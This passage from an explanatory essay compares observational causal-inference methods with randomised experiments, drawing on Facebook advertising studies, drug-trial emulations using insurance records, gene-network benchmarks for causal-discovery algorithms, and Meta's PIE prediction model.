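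In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Most were too high, but some were too low, so an advertiser could not correct them by always lowering them. With so few campaigns, the researchers also couldn't identify what kind of campaign leads to large errors. An advertiser who got the 7.1% estimate for campaign 11 could not have known that it was one of the good ones.

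Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the test with 663 experiments that they chose to represent large ones in the United States. The median experiment had about 7.4 million users. This time the researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely that person was to respond to the ad. They used stratification again, now with a neural network to estimate each user's chance of seeing the ad. They also tried double machine learning, which combines such a model with a second one that predicts purchases. The median lifts were as follows:

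| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. In about three quarters of them, the double machine learning estimate differed from the experimental estimate by a statistically significant amount. Without bias, this would happen in about one comparison in twenty.

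Adjustment did help, since both methods beat the raw comparison about four times out of five. They also did better when a campaign targeted new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the advertiser. New customers rarely buy without seeing an ad, so there is less selection to correct. But the average error remained high even in the favourable cases.

The main problem was hidden common causes, and probably not a lack of positivity. Gordon and colleagues point out that chance affects who sees an ad, since someone might be hiking without internet access that week. But Facebook's software chooses an ad for each person at each moment using information about the auction that the company does not normally keep, so the researchers call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". An observational method might succeed if Facebook stored everything its auctions used,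 but they doubt that any company could justify the cost.

### Drug trials and insurance records

Observational studies of drugs have a better record. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American health insurance records to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a secondary analysis of the project, the team chose trials that were relevant to regulators and had treatments, outcomes and entry criteria that insurance records could capture. The records came from two commercial databases and Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

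The project's method, target trial emulation, starts from a trial protocol, which defines who may take part, which treatments to compare, when follow-up begins and what counts as an outcome. The researchers then find people in the records who fit the protocol and adjust for differences between the treatment groups.

Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between the emulated and the original effects was 0.82. Among the 16 emulations that followed the trial's design most closely, it was 0.93. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite these figures and test whether the pattern holds more widely. Their review covers 106 pairs from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE:

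| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two effects | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Pairs without a statistically significant difference | 79% | 87% |
| Emulated effect within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 69% | 79% |

Among the other 44 pairs, only 68% showed no significant difference. If the two methods had measured the same thing without bias, about 95% would have passed this test. But a pair can also pass because both estimates are imprecise, so the 79% does not measure accuracy. In 59% of pairs, the emulation came within 20% of the trial's result.

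The errors nearly cancelled out, leaving the emulated risk ratios on average only 3% lower than those in the trials. An earlier analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, also found small average differences and large individual ones. The median observational estimate was 8% lower than the trial's, but 43% of comparisons showed differences classified as extreme. A small average difference therefore gives a doctor little assurance about the estimate for a single drug.

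The direction of error varied with the outcome and the data source. Emulations that relied on insurance claims gave risk ratios about 11% lower than the trials did. For a drug meant to prevent the outcome, a lower risk ratio makes the drug look more effective, although the review describes this difference as underestimating the treatment effect.

### Why close emulations agree better

Some disagreements arise because the two studies ask different questions. The secondary analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE linked much of the disagreement to three features of the trials:

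- Some trials started treatment in hospital, and insurance claims do not show drugs that patients receive there.
- Some trials made patients stop an existing medicine when they entered, so the result combined the effect of the new drug with the effect of stopping the old one. Doctors rarely do this in ordinary practice.
- Some drugs take a long time to work, and patients outside trials often stop taking them too early to benefit.

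In the last two cases, and when the populations differ, the observational estimate might be correct for ordinary patients and still differ from the trial's. In two emulations that used records of American veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial. Neither emulation reproduced the trial's result.

Other disagreements come from mistakes in the analysis, and writing down the trial's protocol prevents some of them. For example, patients with failing kidneys can start dialysis early or late. Those who start late must have survived until then, so simply comparing the two groups makes waiting look safer than it is. In Swedish records, a trial emulation that began follow-up at the same point for everyone found almost no difference in mortality, as the corresponding trial had. Analyses that made the survival error reversed the association.

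Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreements mostly come from mismatched designs rather than an inherent weakness of observation. Their results only partly support this. Close emulations agreed better, but the final statistical model, which included delayed effects, hospital treatment and differences in the share of men, explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement. Unmeasured differences between patients and sampling error could each account for some of the rest.

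Every emulation in the review came after its trial had published a result, and only 35% of the studies had publicly registered a protocol. Researchers who know the trial's result may keep adjusting their analysis until they reach it, even without meaning to. The review cites an earlier study by Lars Hemkens and others of 16 cases in which the observational result came first. The observational studies in those cases overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality by about 31% on average. They were not formal emulations, so the larger error may reflect weaker designs as well as the lack of a known answer.

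Drug effects may also be easier to estimate from observational data than ad effects. When doctors choose between two similar medicines for the same disease, the patients who get each are often alike, whereas Facebook's software is designed to show ads to people who are likely to respond. This explanation is plausible but unproven. In the review, emulations that compared a drug with a similar active drug did not agree with their trials noticeably better than other emulations did.

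### Algorithms that search for causal graphs

To test an algorithm that infers causal structure, researchers need to know the right answer, and for real systems they seldom do. One solution is to use pairs of variables whose causal direction is obvious. In 2016, Joris Mooij and others published tests on 100 such pairs, including altitude and temperature. Altitude affects temperature, not the other way round. The correct answers came from background knowledge like this, not from experiments. One of the best methods, which assumes that noise is added to the effect, chose the right direction in 63% of pairs, plus or minus 10 points. Guessing would get 50%, so this is weak evidence that the method works on real data.

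Most developers have tested their algorithms on simulated data instead, where they know the graph because they wrote it. But a simulation can give the answer away through the scales of its variables. Consider three equations in which every noise term has variance 1:

- A = N₁
- B = A + N₂
- C = B + N₃

The variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable has the variation of its cause plus some of its own. Sorting the variables from least to most variable therefore recovers the causal order. But changing the units can change the order of the variances, as with the equal-variance method in an earlier section.

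*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) describes a deliberately simple program that sorts variables by variance and then uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. On common simulated benchmarks, it matched some of the leading algorithms. When the researchers rescaled every variable to have the same variance, those algorithms no longer found the right graph. Their earlier success had depended on differences in variance that the designers of the simulations had probably not noticed.

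Genetics offers a harder test. Biologists can now reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measure the activity of many others in the same cell. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such datasets, each with about 160,000 cells. The experimenters suppressed 622 different genes in one dataset and 383 in the other. Each dataset also includes more than 10,000 unaltered cells.

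Nobody knows the full network of influences among these genes, so the benchmark checks algorithms against two substitutes for it. One is a set of databases of known gene and protein interactions, which are incomplete and favour well-studied genes. The other is a held-out fifth of the experimental data, which is used to test whether suppressing gene A changes the activity of gene B, as it should if an algorithm has drawn an arrow from A to B. This test does not distinguish direct effects from effects that pass through other genes.

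In the first round of tests, algorithms that used the experimental data did no better overall than those that used only unaltered cells. In theory, the experiments should have helped, because they reveal causal directions that passive data leave undetermined. Yet GIES, which extends the passive-data search method GES to experimental data, did not outperform GES. Two methods with little or no causal theory behind them did well. One predicts each gene's activity from the others, and the other is the variance-sorting program, which ranked first on one of the two datasets.

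The experiments may still have contained useful information. Many of the algorithms could not handle so many genes at once, so the researchers split the genes into smaller groups, which turns genes outside a group into hidden common causes. Genes also regulate each other in loops, but most of the algorithms assume that they don't. A public competition soon produced methods that used the experiments better. *The CausalBench challenge* (2023) reports that four of them improved as they received data on more suppressed genes.

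One of the four, Mean Difference, is hardly a search algorithm. It draws an arrow from gene A to gene B if suppressing A greatly changes B's average activity. The benchmark's main score rewards arrows between genes with large experimental effects, which favours Mean Difference. Its success confirms that experiments on A help predict the results of further experiments on A, but does not show that anyone has recovered the network.

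Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested six methods on simulated and real cells. They scored the simulated results from 0 to 1, penalising false arrows more than missing ones. With ten simulated genes, plenty of data and no measurement noise, the two best algorithms scored 0.92 and 0.90. Mean Difference scored 0.80, partly because it counts indirect effects as direct ones. A method that ignores which gene the experimenter suppressed scored 0.53. Experimenting on more genes generally improved the scores, but the number of cells also grew, which may explain part of the gain.

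The advantage disappeared in a more realistic simulation, with 40 genes and the measurement noise of real instruments, where Mean Difference did best. On real melanoma cells, the algorithms disagreed about most arrows. With all 221 suppressed genes included, no two methods shared more than 4.8% of the arrows that either drew, so their networks cannot all be close to the complete one. Sprengel and Velten call performance on real data unreliable and advise biologists to interpret such networks with caution.

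### Whether correlations predict experiments

In the essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues from older evidence that even the best correlational research does little or no better than chance at predicting the results of randomised experiments, usually because the correlated variables share a cause. One of the essay's examples is a 1987 study by Fraker and Maynard of a government jobs programme. None of 12 observational estimates came reasonably close to the experimental result for one group of participants, and 4 of 12 did for another.

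The Facebook results fit this picture, but the drug results do not. A correlation of 0.58 across all pairs, or 0.83 for close emulations, is far better than chance. The emulations and trials in the review agreed about statistical significance only half of the time, but so would two unbiased studies of the same real effect if each had an even chance of reaching significance. Later work on the jobs evidence was also more favourable. Gordon and colleagues note that Guido Imbens applied improved methods to data from a similar 1986 comparison and reproduced the experimental results, though these had been public for decades by then.

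Gwern also suggests that the failures occur because, in a large causal graph, the number of correlated pairs grows faster than the number of pairs in which one variable affects the other. Gwern admits to having no proof, and whether the claim is true depends on the shape of the graph. If one variable directly affects ten others and nothing else is connected, all 55 pairs are correlated but only 10 are causal. If the same 11 variables form a chain, all 55 pairs can again be correlated, and in every pair the earlier variable affects the later one. The same is true if an arrow connects every pair, so a dense graph does not by itself make causal relations rare. It does create many common causes, which can make the size of a correlation misleading even when the effect is real.

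The favourable and unfavourable results also come from different kinds of question. Drugs that reach a large trial have usually shown some promise already, and the RCT-DUPLICATE team left out trials that it could not imitate with its records. Gwern is writing about any correlation that somebody might take for a cause, including those between diet and lifespan in a survey. Observational evidence could therefore have a low success rate across all such correlations and a high one in careful studies of approved medicines.

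Gwern wished for a large collection of proposed causal relations, each tested by a randomised experiment, to calculate how often such proposals are right. Advertising now has something similar. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, updated April 2026) describes a model trained on 2,226 experiments at Meta. The model learns how an ad's true effect relates to ordinary records, such as how many people clicked on the ad and then bought something, and uses this to predict the effect of campaigns without a control group.

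The method uses past experiments to correct observational figures, rather than trying to remove hidden common causes. If clicks overstated the effect fourfold in every past experiment, an advertiser could divide the next figure by four without knowing why. For campaigns outside the training data, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra sales or other responses per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's usual count of purchases after a click. The gain was smaller for decisions about whether a campaign had been worth its cost, where the model disagreed with the experiments in 8% to 12% of cases and the usual count disagreed in 12% to 20%.

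These predictions are only partly observational, because the correction comes from thousands of interventions. The model explained 37% of the variation when trained on 50 experiments and 72% when trained on 400. Its accuracy also depends on new campaigns resembling old ones. Its score fell by 25 percentage points when it predicted the results of travel companies from those of other industries, and by 21 points when it predicted across years. An advertising platform that relies on such a model therefore has to keep running experiments to check it.
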